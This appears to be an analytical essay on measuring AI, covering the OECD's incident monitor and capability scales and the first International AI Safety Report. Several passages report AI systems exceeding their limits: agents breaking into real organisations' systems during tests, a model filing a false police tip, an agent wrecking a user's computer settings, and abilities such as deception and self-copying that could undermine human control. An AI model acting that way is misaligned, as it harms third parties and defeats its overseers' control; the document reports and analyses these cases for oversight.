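Incident counts are rising in both databases. Content-related incidents in the OECD's monitor rose from about 50 a month in early 2020 to over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026, according to a chart relayed in Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*. Stanford's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to the security firm RockCyber.

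Some changes in these series come from how the data is collected. The OECD replaced its older classification software in November 2024, in the middle of the monitor's steepest rise, and is still relabelling earlier entries. The 2022 dip in the AI Incident Database reflected limits on collection, as RockCyber notes.

Even with an unchanged method, the number of entries depends on three things besides the software's accuracy:

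entries = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that the press reports

The following invented figures for a medical chatbot show how they can move in different directions.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 100 million | 300 million |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total harms | 100 | 150 |
| Share reported in the press | 10% | 20% |
| Entries | 10 | 30 |

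The number of entries could triple while total harm rises by half and the risk of each use falls by half. A change in language coverage could add entries, just as greater press interest could. If Event Registry added hundreds of Indonesian newspapers, the monitor would find more Indonesian incidents even if nothing had changed in Indonesia.

Wider use of chatbots also makes small failures newsworthy. *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (OECD, 2026) covers a fault that lasted less than an hour and drew more than 2,000 user reports.

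The OECD removes the effect of growing press interest in AI by dividing the number of incidents by the total number of AI news events. On that measure the rise disappears. The OECD writes on the live page that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news", and its developers reported at a 2026 conference that the rate per AI news event is stable. However, this adjusted figure does not measure risk. If a stock market crash filled the papers with stories about AI companies, the share of incidents would fall even if people were suffering just as much harm.

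The same caution applies to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. A theme's share can fall because journalists have become more interested in another. When the AI Incident Database analyzed its own reports, it found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018, which reflects journalists' interests at least as much as where AI was doing harm.

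To measure risk, the OECD would need to divide the number of harms by exposure, separately for each kind of system and harm. Exposure could be measured in conversations for a chatbot, miles for a driverless car, or tasks for an agent. Companies hold most of these figures and rarely publish them. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reports one of the few examples. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 exercises in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three break-ins, or about one per 47,000 exercises. Another company could compare this rate with its own if it ran similar tests.

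### What the press finds out late

Anthropic's review also shows that incidents can enter the databases months after they happen, a problem no denominator can fix. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* dates the earliest break-in to April, but nobody noticed any of the break-ins until the company searched its records. Both databases use the disclosure date of 30 July, which human editing did not correct, so a monthly chart places an April event in July.

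A false police tip took nearly as long to become public. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the company discovered this on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A monitor that depends on news could not have recorded the incident during the 83 days before Anthropic published its account.

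The OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public, which is one of the main arguments for making companies report them. Companies also have evidence that journalists usually can't get. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records of the tools an agent used and the reasoning it wrote out as it worked, and give them to investigators on request. One of its examples is an agent that changed the settings on a user's computer until the machine stopped working. A news story can describe the damage, but preventing a repeat requires knowing why the agent made those changes.

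Still, a media-based monitor needs no new law and no help from the companies involved. The 20 entries from early December came from ten countries, including Egypt, South Korea and Switzerland, and an international reporting system with that reach would take years to negotiate. Publicity can also help uncover other cases. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it published the results nine days after that disclosure.

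Mandatory reporting would also have helped only a little in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip and another nine to tell the police. A law requiring a report within 48 hours of discovery would have saved a week. To shorten the 72-day delay, the law would also have to make companies search their agents' records regularly, which would cost more.

The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions to the monitor. These would improve the evidence on harms that someone has already noticed. The monitor will still depend on companies to look for trouble that agents cause during the companies' own tests.

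## The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

On 3 June 2025 the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation released the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that rate AI against human abilities. They cover AI capability, which the Observatory's country figures and incident counts do not measure. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for full equivalence with humans. The highest rating on any scale was level 3.

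### Testing AI on questions written for people

The centre began with an existing OECD test, the Survey of Adult Skills, which measures how well people aged 16 to 65 read, work with numbers and solve problems with computers. In 2016 the centre asked 11 computer scientists to judge which of the survey's questions a computer could answer. They put computers at about Level 2 on the survey's scale, and more than half of adults in OECD countries score at or below that level. The OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, published in 2017, concluded that only 13% of workers used these skills every day with a proficiency clearly above that of computers.

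The centre asked the experts to imagine what a research team could build from existing techniques with a budget of $1 million and a year to prepare. No computer took the test. For the follow-up in 2021, which the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes, 11 experts judged 57 reading questions and 56 number questions. Six of the experts had taken part in 2016. For each question, they rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that AI could answer it. They answered alone, then saw the group's averages, discussed their disagreements for four hours and could revise their answers. A question counted as one AI could answer if most of the experts thought so.

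The experts judged that AI could answer about 80% of the reading questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. That is close to the performance of an adult at Level 3, and only 10% of adults do better. For the number questions, the figure was about two-thirds, but the experts disagreed sharply. The figure depends partly on what each expert had in mind. Some pictured a separate program for each question, while others pictured one system that could reason about all of them and gave lower marks. The centre brought in four specialists in mathematical AI to judge the number questions again, but this did not settle the disagreement.

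Human tests can also mislead when they are used to assess AI. One question asks people to count the bottles in a picture of packaged bottles. Nearly any adult can do this, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating because the packaging made many of the bottles unrecognisable to a computer. The question therefore tested vision instead of the number skills it was meant to test. Tests can overstate AI's abilities too, because developers can train a system to do well on one test without giving it the broader skill.

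In 2021, the experts expected AI to solve all the survey's reading and number questions by 2026. Later results suggest they were right. According to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly review, several models now match or beat human baselines in competition mathematics and on PhD-level science questions. These tasks are much harder than the survey's questions, but they do not test the forecast directly. In 2023, the centre also compared GPT models with 15-year-olds on PISA, the OECD's international school test. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* takes it as known that ChatGPT can outperform most students on tests of this kind.

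School-style tests become saturated, and they also leave out most of what people do at work, such as calming a room full of children or laying roof tiles. The centre therefore set out to cover the whole range of human abilities, including physical and social ones.

### Why an education team rates AI

A child who starts primary school in 2026 will look for a first job around 2040, so officials who write a curriculum today have to guess what machines will be able to do by then. In the foreword to the 2017 report, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, called for much more systematic information on the capabilities of computers, so that schools could prepare workers "for their future, rather than our past". The project team still asks, on the OECD's page *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI over the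 next few decades, and what education would help most people develop them. Labour ministries also want to know this, and Germany's paid for some of the early work, according to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021).

This purpose explains why the scales describe human abilities and not work tasks or test scores. A modern economy has thousands of tasks, possibly tens of thousands, and most draw on several abilities at once, so a minister can follow nine abilities more easily. The OECD also argues that human abilities hardly change, so the scales can stay the same as individual benchmarks become outdated.

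The scales' purpose also limits what they cover. None rates how well AI can break into computers or help make a weapon, because those abilities matter little to a person planning a curriculum.

### From evidence to a level

The OECD credits 32 experts with writing the scales and another 25 with reviewing them. Fourteen people wrote the scale for social interaction, while one person wrote the scale for manipulation and another wrote the one for knowledge, learning and memory.

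Each scale divides an ability into dimensions and describes five levels, with every dimension becoming more demanding from one level to the next. The language scale has six dimensions: the handling of meaning, the forms of communication (such as speech and text), the number of languages, and the capacity to draw on knowledge, to reason and to learn. AI researchers often have standard tests for the middle levels but few for the upper ones, so the writers had to rely on their own judgement there.

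The next step was to match existing systems to the descriptions. The evidence for these matches in the OECD's chapter on the scales is very uneven, with some of the best for vision. In a sample of 120 of more than 600 computer vision applications, half were rated at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, and only three at level 4. Another 32 ratings covered component skills, based on the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT's answers. Both methods suggested that level 3 was the highest level with robust performance.

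Metacognition means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning. To assess it, researchers estimated how much metacognition each question in three existing benchmarks demands, then compared the estimates with language models' scores. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so its indicator is based on examples. The evidence for knowledge, learning and memory came from how engineers design the systems rather than from the systems' scores.

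A rating is the highest level at which AI performs accurately and consistently. Occasional successes are not enough, so three vision applications at level 4 did not raise the rating for vision. In its overview of the ratings, the OECD requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, but in its chapter on method it requires all of them. The experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language but rated them 3, which is possible only under the "most aspects" rule.

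Neither version specifies the success rate a system needs to reach a level, although this choice matters here as it does for METR's time horizons. Two experts who agree on every test result could still choose different levels if one requires a 50% success rate and the other 80%.

### The nine ratings

| Scale | Level | Example at that level | What AI lacked for a higher or more secure rating |
|---|---|---|---|
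| Language | 3 | GPT-4o | Sound analytical reasoning; freedom from invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o has no body or sense of identity; AIBO is poor at solving social problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning and checking programs that follow explicit logical rules | Reliability on problems in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system | Intentions of its own; the ability to assess its own work |
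| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models | The ability to handle unfamiliar information and evaluate its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | The vision system of a high-end driverless car | The ability to cope with large changes in lighting or in the objects themselves |
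| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | The ability to work in cluttered, changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots | Reliability in tasks with several steps and in work with people |

No single machine has this profile, because each rating reflects the best kind of system for that ability. The table combines a chatbot's language with a game-playing program's creativity and a factory robot's grip. On problem solving, the OECD rated language models at only level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle, below much older programs that plan deliveries or check computer chip designs. Anyone who reads the nine ratings as a description of ChatGPT will overestimate it on some scales.

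All nine ratings are at level 2 or 3, which the OECD calls an indirect consequence of how it built the scales. It used the lower levels for what AI had already achieved and the upper levels for what remained. AI was behind humans on every scale, but the number of levels between AI and humans depends on where the OECD set the boundaries between levels.

The language scale shows what the steps are like.

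| Level | What the system can do with language | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in written text, in one language, with no knowledge of the world. People write all its rules. | Keyword search on the web |
| 2 | Writes grammatically and does basic analysis, with knowledge from one collection of texts. Handles two forms of communication in the most widely documented languages. Improving it requires retraining. | Working out the grammar of a sentence |
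| 3 | Reliably understands and expresses the correct meaning, with knowledge from many collections and some logic and social reasoning. Handles most forms of communication and a variety of languages. Improves through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material. | Marking essays; sorting texts by type |
| 4 | Interprets context and analyses complex subjects with knowledge on the scale of the web. Handles all forms of communication and very diverse languages, including some with little material to learn from. Learns continuously between major versions. | Dialogue |
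| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically and has up-to-the-minute knowledge. Can pick up any language from a small amount of data and never stops learning. | Describing videos; structured reasoning |

The descriptions do not always match the reasons the OECD gives for its ratings. One reason it placed language models only at the threshold of level 3 was that they could not learn continuously, which the scale does not require until level 4. The OECD itself points out an inconsistency in how the scales treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts. On the knowledge scale, hallucination disappears at level 5, but the metacognition scale already requires a system to evaluate knowledge critically at level 3. The OECD says it may need to harmonise the scales in a later version.

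### The tenth scale

*OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025), a summary on an EU website about digital skills, lists ten indicators because it counts the OECD's draft scale for consciousness as a finished indicator. In its abstract for the technical report, the OECD describes this scale as a "further draft indicator" that it did not include in the beta release.

The abstract gives no reason for leaving it out, but the acknowledgements show that the OECD sought specialist help. In the technical report, the OECD (2025) thanks 33 expert authors, 32 of whom are named on the nine published scales. The other is Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. The reviewers and advisers included Eric Schwitzgebel and Matthias Michel, philosophers who also study consciousness.

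Consciousness was probably left out because it did not suit the purpose of the scales. The other nine describe things a system can do that employers pay people to do. Scientists also have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and publishing a level for it would have looked like an official OECD position on whether AI systems have experiences.

### Old ratings in new products

The OECD settled its ratings in November 2024 and released them about seven months later. In the meantime, OpenAI released o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, two models that reason at length before they answer. The experts had considered an early version of o1, o3's predecessor, and found it too unreliable for level 3 in problem solving. They left o3 and R1 to the next edition.

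The OECD promised a first update to the indicators for early 2026. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which drew comments in February 2026, still describes them as a beta version and lists updating them as a priority for the year. The OECD has since added a new product based on the scales to the project page, but the page shows no revised ratings. The official assessment of AI capabilities therefore still appears to be the one from November 2024.

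If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates, it nearly tripled between the OECD's rating and the rating's release, and had grown roughly fiftyfold by December 2026.

The OECD has been using the scales, including as a basis for scenarios of future AI progress. *AI's Implications for work*, an OECD conference session on 1 April 2026, introduced a database of what AI means for different occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, compares the level of each ability that an occupation needs with AI's current level. A small gap means that AI is close to having the abilities the job requires. Office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD stresses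 that the measure does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what society wants.

A teaching example shows why the age of the ratings matters. The OECD tentatively judges that adapting lessons to different pupils takes level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI is rated 3, 2 and 2 on those scales. Subtracting gives gaps of 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 7. If an update raised AI's problem-solving rating to 3, the total would fall to 6, and AI would look closer to doing the task even though its ability had improved before the update. Neither the paper's abstract nor Digital Watch mentions new ratings, so the exposure measure probably uses the old ones and understates how exposed some office and professional jobs are.

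### How the ratings compare with AI in 2026

The problem-solving rating most clearly needs revision. At level 2, a system solves problems stated in the standard terms of a field such as mathematics or medicine. At level 3, it can start from a description in everyday language and work out the structure of the problem. Mathematical Olympiad questions are very difficult, but they are stated in standard mathematical terms. The gold-medal results that Bengio and colleagues report are therefore good evidence that language models have passed level 1, where the OECD had put them, but weak evidence that they have reached level 3.

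SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is closer to the level 3 description. A model receives a real bug report, often in a user's own words, and must find and fix the fault in a large program. The best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to Business Data Solutions. The benchmark is public, so contamination may explain some of the rise, but models now also complete week-long tasks in METR's tests. Together these results strongly support level 3, at least in technical subjects.

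Level 4 is harder to establish. It requires a system to read a complicated social situation, notice which problem needs solving and learn from experience. Most benchmarks state the problem, so even a perfect score does not show whether the system would have noticed it. The less favourable results from 2026, on METR's evaluation-design task and Epoch AI's staff tasks, come from more open-ended work like this.

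The same coding results do not raise the rating for knowledge, learning and memory, because computer programming is a typical task at level 3, which AI had already reached in 2024. Level 4 requires a system to learn step by step from its interactions with the world, so a model that fixes every bug in a benchmark but remembers nothing of it afterwards would remain at level 3.

This scale will become awkward to apply as AI does more research. The OECD gives scientific research as a typical task at level 5, but its description of that level requires a system to combine many kinds of learning and memory and to adapt in real time. An AI that made discoveries without learning from them would match the level 5 example but only the level 3 description.

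On the language scale, doubts about analytical reasoning kept models at the threshold of level 3. Those doubts are much weaker now that several models match human baselines on PhD-level science questions, so level 3 looks secure. Whether any system has reached level 4 depends largely on abilities that these scores do not measure, such as how well it works in languages with little written material. Chatbots already engage in dialogue, the typical level 4 task, with hundreds of millions of people.

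### Criticisms and the OECD's replies

On this evidence, two years of very fast progress might raise one of these three ratings by a single level, so critics can fairly question how useful such coarse scales are for tracking the pace of AI. The OECD says it wanted levels that differ clearly in kind and that people outside the field could understand, and that the scales are too broad for judging specific applications. That is reasonable for an education ministry planning 15 years ahead, but less helpful to a government that wants to know whether progress has sped up since last year, because a system can improve a great deal before it meets the whole description of the next level. Like benchmark scores, the levels show which systems rank higher but not by how much, so an average of the nine ratings would mean very little.

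Comparing AI with humans causes other difficulties. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, which the OECD says it needs to clarify. The logical programs at level 2 for problem solving already outperform every human at their narrow tasks. A chatbot loses marks on social interaction for having no body, however well it handles a conversation. The OECD plans to consider adding abilities beyond human ones, but it defends the comparison, arguing that people understand human abilities better than benchmark scores.

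That defence is weaker when the OECD proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for artificial general intelligence. An AI could transform science and most office work while its robots still struggled to unload a dishwasher, a level 4 manipulation task. A government that waited for level 5 on every scale would recognise the change very late. The individual scales are more useful than the combined threshold because they would at least show which abilities had arrived first.

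The reliance on expert judgement is harder to avoid, because nobody has good tests for the upper levels. In the 2021 dispute over number questions, specialists disagreed widely even about precise questions, and a paragraph describing "level 4" is more open to interpretation than a test question. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings and has invited them to send evidence. It has opened an online repository where they can submit benchmarks for any of the scales. It also planned a workshop on missing tests in 2026 and planned to begin developing new ones in 2027.

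To address the slow revisions, the OECD has proposed regular updates and a monthly survey of AI experts, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago. It planned to launch the survey in 2026. A monthly survey would suit the pace of AI much better than a report every few years, and it could pick up early work on abilities that no benchmark covers yet. It would still collect opinions, so the OECD would need to publish how widely the experts disagreed as well as the capability level they chose.

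## The first International AI Safety Report, 2023 to January 2025

The OECD wrote its capability scales mainly for people who plan education and jobs. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 were more worried about safety.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records the mandate for an independent review of research on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the best ones of the day. The review would summarise existing work and identify research priorities, without producing new material or making policy recommendations. It would be published before the next summit. As host, the British government chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a member of the UN's scientific advisory board who had won the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing.

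The OECD's Recommendation calls for indicators that allow comparisons between countries, but the Bletchley statement doesn't mention indicators. Bengio's team was to summarise research, so most of the report's numbers are ones that other researchers and companies had chosen to produce. The mandate covered capabilities and risks but not benefits, which also shaped the report's figures.

### Who drafts, who comments and who decides

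The project's rules date from February 2024 and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give most of the power to the Chair.

| Role | Who chooses them | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The British government | Decides the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording |
| Writing group | The Chair | Drafts the report |
| Senior advisers | The Chair | Advise the writers |
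| Expert Advisory Panel | Each participating government or organisation nominates one person | Meets at least twice to comment on drafts |
| Secretariat | The British government, with some staff from Mila, Bengio's research institute | Collects the panel's comments and coordinates edits |

The panel includes both officials and outside experts. In January 2025, the American nominee worked for the Department of Commerce and Japan's worked for Sony.

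When panel members disagree about the text, the Chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. No government can veto a sentence, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line. The UK government's rules require the writers to stay neutral on policy, state where experts agree, and explain where and why they don't.

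These rules protect the writers from governments, but they don't make governments' influence visible. If a panel member persuades the writers to soften a sentence in an early draft, readers won't know, because only the disagreements that remain at the end go on record.

The British government also has a larger role than any other government. It chose the Chair, runs the secretariat and owns the copyright. Bengio writes in the foreword that the government agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The UK government (2025) said in a press release that it would keep the secretariat only until a suitable long-term international home was agreed.

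### The interim report and Ireland's objections

Seventy-five experts had about six months to write the interim version, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which they completed in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit. Bengio excluded AI companies to avoid conflicts of interest and took comments from only a few civil society groups. In a closing note, the report acknowledges that this left gaps, since companies do much of the research, and invites both groups to send evidence for the full report.

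The full report lists 14 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu. OpenAI is not among them, although many of the report's most striking figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

The interim report's "Differing views" page features only one panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, who called the general tone "excessively negative". The text acknowledged that the future of AI was still open, but Seoighe feared that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. In a second note, Seoighe asked for more on how AI affects education, democracy and the information people rely on, and for coverage of regulatory as well as technical approaches. Seoighe also considered the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission.

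The complaint about tone is fair, but the writers had limited room to address it. The Bletchley statement had called for a report on risks, and a report that leaves out benefits will sound gloomy even if every sentence is accurate. The full report softens the tone a little by adding, near the beginning, that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications. That sentence is missing from the same passage in the interim version. The second note had less effect, and the full report's contents list no section on education or on human rights assessments.

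The full report has no section for differing views either. The panel may have been satisfied, or its members may not have thought a formal objection was worth the trouble. Even so, the experts write in both editions that they still disagree on questions "minor and major", and readers can't tell who disagreed about what.

### The full report and its late note

The full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The number of experts had risen to 96, including the panel members nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and now the OECD.

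The report covers evidence from before 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's on some of the hardest tests of programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It was too late to rewrite the report, so Bengio added a two-page note at the front. He wrote that one of the results was a breakthrough on a test that many experts, "including myself", had thought was out of reach until recently. He advised people to read all the risk assessments knowing that AI had since become more capable. He also warned that there was no public information yet on how o3 performed in real use.

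The note was a sensible fix, and footnotes in the main summary direct readers to it. But the report's description of the best models had gone out of date in under two months, before publication.

### Inputs and capabilities as of January 2025

The report's clearest indicators are for inputs. Bengio's team gave these growth rates for the most advanced models.

| Input | Approximate growth per year |
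|---|---|
| Computing power for the main stage of training | 4 times |
| Amount of training data | 2.5 times |
| Energy for the chips during training | 3 times |
| Efficiency of the training methods | 3 times (less certain) |
| Efficiency of the hardware | 1.3 times |

If a developer uses four times as much computing power each year and each unit achieves three times as much, the effective increase is about twelvefold a year. The amount of computing a dollar buys grew only about 1.35-fold a year, so developers must have roughly tripled their spending on computing each year to use four times as much.

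The International AI Safety Report projected that, if the trend continued, some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest model of 2023, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030. These figures roughly match quadrupling every year, which gives a factor of 64 after three years and about 16,000 after seven. The report judged this pace probably feasible until 2030 if investment continued. The largest training runs would then need one to five gigawatts of electricity, and one company had already bought a data centre with a supply of almost one gigawatt. The report expressed much less confidence about what the extra computing power would achieve.

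For capabilities, the report relies mostly on benchmarks:

- On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the best score rose from 33% in June 2023 to 70% in September 2024, about the level of people with PhDs in the relevant subject.
- On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, scores rose from around 5% in 2021 to 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 model in 2024.
- On a selection of real software faults from SWE-bench, the best system's success rate rose from 22% to 45% between April and August 2024.

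Running a model was also getting cheaper. A million words from a GPT-3-level system cost about $25 in 2022 and almost $1 a year later.

The first International AI Safety Report came out before METR published its time horizons, but it included two results that compare AI with human working time. In one experiment, AI agents did better than expert engineers at AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but worse when both had eight hours. In another, models working without guidance couldn't solve any hacking exercise that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. These results show that AI's abilities were uneven, with a limit of several hours in AI research and a few minutes in hacking.

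The report also states that most experts believed AI could not yet do useful housework with a robot, consistently avoid false statements, or carry out projects lasting several days on its own. METR's later results show that the last of these limitations is out of date for programming.

The first International AI Safety Report said that nobody kept a comprehensive, up-to-date index of AI capabilities. The nine scales the OECD published four months later are comprehensive but already out of date.

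### Thirteen risks, and the evidence for each

Bengio's team sorted the risks into three groups: deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI. The table gives a main figure or finding for each. Some of the figures come from the report's chapters on capabilities.

| Risk | Evidence in the January 2025 report |
|---|---|
| **Misuse** | |
| Fake content that harms individuals | 43% of people aged 16 and over in the UK said they had seen a deepfake in the past six months |
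| Manipulation of public opinion | Only 8 of 99 studies of fake news tried to measure its direct effects |
| Cyberattacks | o1 found 79% of the software weaknesses in one test; GPT-4o, released four months earlier, found 21% |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of experts with PhDs 72% of the time |
| **Malfunctions** | |
| Unreliable answers | Individual cases, such as invented precedents in legal documents |
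| Bias | Many studies of particular groups, but no agreed overall measure |
| Loss of control | Early signs in o1 of several abilities that could help an AI escape oversight |
| **Systemic risks** | |
| Labour market | 63% of professional software developers in a 2024 survey used AI tools, up from 44% |
| Global divide in AI research | Research concentrated in a few Western countries and China |
| Market concentration | A single company may own 10% to 40% of the AI chips in the world's data centres |
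| Environment | AI's electricity use in 2026 projected to equal that of Austria or Finland |
| Privacy | No evidence so far of widespread violations |
| Copyright | Owners of data rapidly restricting access to it |

Very few of these figures measure harm. The deepfake survey counts people who saw fake content, whether or not they lost money or suffered abuse because of it. The labour figure measures programmers' use of AI rather than job losses. In its section on reliability, the International AI Safety Report mentions the OECD's incident monitor as one way to track failures but gives no numbers from it.

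The biological evidence shows that a test score can be a poor measure of the danger it is meant to indicate. Making and using a biological weapon takes a plan, materials, laboratory skill, a way to produce the agent in quantity and a way to release it. The 72% figure covers only the plan, but it was enough for OpenAI to raise its assessment of the biological risk from "low" to "medium". OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices, however, and Bengio's team pointed out that a good plan does not make a beginner capable of carrying it out. Governments also keep much of the relevant evidence secret.

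The figures on o1 came from OpenAI, which sells the model. The report discloses such ties by marking with an asterisk every source that an AI company published and every preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. Excluding the marked sources, however, would remove most of the report's recent evidence on biological weapons.

Loss of control has the weakest indicators. The report lists ten abilities that might, in some combination, let an AI system undermine human control, such as deceiving people, copying itself and developing other AI systems. OpenAI ran or commissioned tests for all ten before it released o1. But nobody knew which combination would be enough, and many of the abilities had no widely accepted benchmark. The experts agreed that the systems of the time could not undermine human control.

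The list is broad because it was meant to cover both harms that had already happened and ones that might come later. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), narrows the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### How the report dealt with disagreement about pace

The experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve, even over the next few months. The International AI Safety Report said that both the evidence and expert opinion were compatible with slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress.

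Most of the disagreement was about scaling, the practice of training models with more computing power and data. Those who expected fast progress pointed to scaling laws, regular relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it predicts the next word. These laws had held as training compute grew by a factor of between a million and a billion. Larger models had also overcome many weaknesses of smaller models that could hardly write a paragraph.

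Sceptics replied that a scaling law is only a pattern in past data and may not hold in future. Even if it does, better prediction of the next word doesn't guarantee any particular skill. They also suspected that models relied heavily on memorised patterns. In one study, adding an obviously irrelevant sentence to primary school maths problems cut the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%. The success of o1 complicated the sceptics' argument, because much of its improvement came from letting the model work longer on each problem. Developers therefore had another way to improve models if larger training runs stopped helping.

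The International AI Safety Report drew conditional conclusions instead of trying to settle this disagreement. If progress was extremely rapid, the report could not rule out that AI would gain the abilities needed for loss of control within several years. If progress was slower, it considered this unlikely. Conditional conclusions suit a divided group because people who disagree completely about the pace of AI can accept both statements.

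The report is less helpful to a minister who has to make a decision, because it gives no probabilities for the three speeds of progress. It also doesn't define them in numbers, so nobody can say with certainty which of them came true. Ajeya Cotra's numerical forecast for 2026 was much easier to check. In his own late note, Bengio went slightly further than the group and wrote that progress "may remain high or even accelerate".

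The report argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act too late. The report gives the example of cheating with AI at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. It suggests that early warning systems could help, such as rules that automatically trigger a precaution when new evidence of a risk appears. Such rules would make the choice of indicators much more important, since a poor indicator could trigger the precaution too late or for no reason.

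### Is safety a property of the model?

A week after publication, Dobbe (2025), a researcher at Delft University of Technology, wrote a response titled *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, which became more widely available in March. Dobbe argues that the report treats safety too narrowly as a technical matter. Researchers in Dobbe's field, system safety, have studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. They treat safety as a property of a whole system, which includes the people who use the software, their training and the rules they work under. On this view, nobody can say whether an AI model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

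Engineers can measure reliability, unlike safety, in a single component. Dobbe accuses the report of confusing the two and gives two examples of how they differ. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather predictions in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

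Dobbe traces the confusion to the report's glossary. The glossary defines a system as one or more models plus components such as an interface or a content filter, which leaves out the user. It defines safety mainly as "avoiding harmful outputs". These definitions make it easy to overlook remedies such as staff training, working procedures or a ban on certain uses. Dobbe also objects that the report describes malfunctions as harm that users did not intend, when the developers could often have foreseen it. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that hospitals or power grids would often do better with simpler systems.

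Much of the report is closer to Dobbe's position than its glossary suggests, because it describes failures of a wider system and not of a model alone. Bengio's team gives two main causes for unreliable answers, technical limits and people's mistaken beliefs about what a model can do. The team also blames the pressure on companies to release products before testing them adequately. In the section on cyberattacks, it warns that hospitals may be slow to adopt AI defences because they have small security budgets and complicated old networks. The section on loss of control includes cases where people stop checking a machine they have come to trust.

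For some risks, what the model can do is a central question, and test scores are a reasonable way to begin answering it. System safety works best when somebody is responsible for the whole system, as an airline is. But if a criminal downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, nobody responsible designs the system around it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

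The weather example also weakens Dobbe's conclusion. If good procedures can make flying safe despite wrong forecasts, they might make some uses of an unreliable chatbot safe too. Dobbe would probably reply that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to design procedures for all of them. That is a good argument for restricting its use in dangerous settings, but it does not show that every use is unsafe.

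The criticism is strongest on remedies. The report's third part is titled "Technical approaches to risk management". It recognises the need for system safety, with attention to organisations and human behaviour, but Dobbe notes that the executive summary leaves this out. This technical focus also affects the indicators. A system-safety engineer would want to know how often AI contributes to accidents and near misses in hospitals or law firms, but the report has almost no such figures.

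The rule against policy recommendations may have contributed to this, because a training requirement or a ban looks much more like policy than a content filter does. But the rule still allowed the report to summarise the evidence on whether such requirements and bans work, and Seoighe had asked for something very similar eight months earlier.

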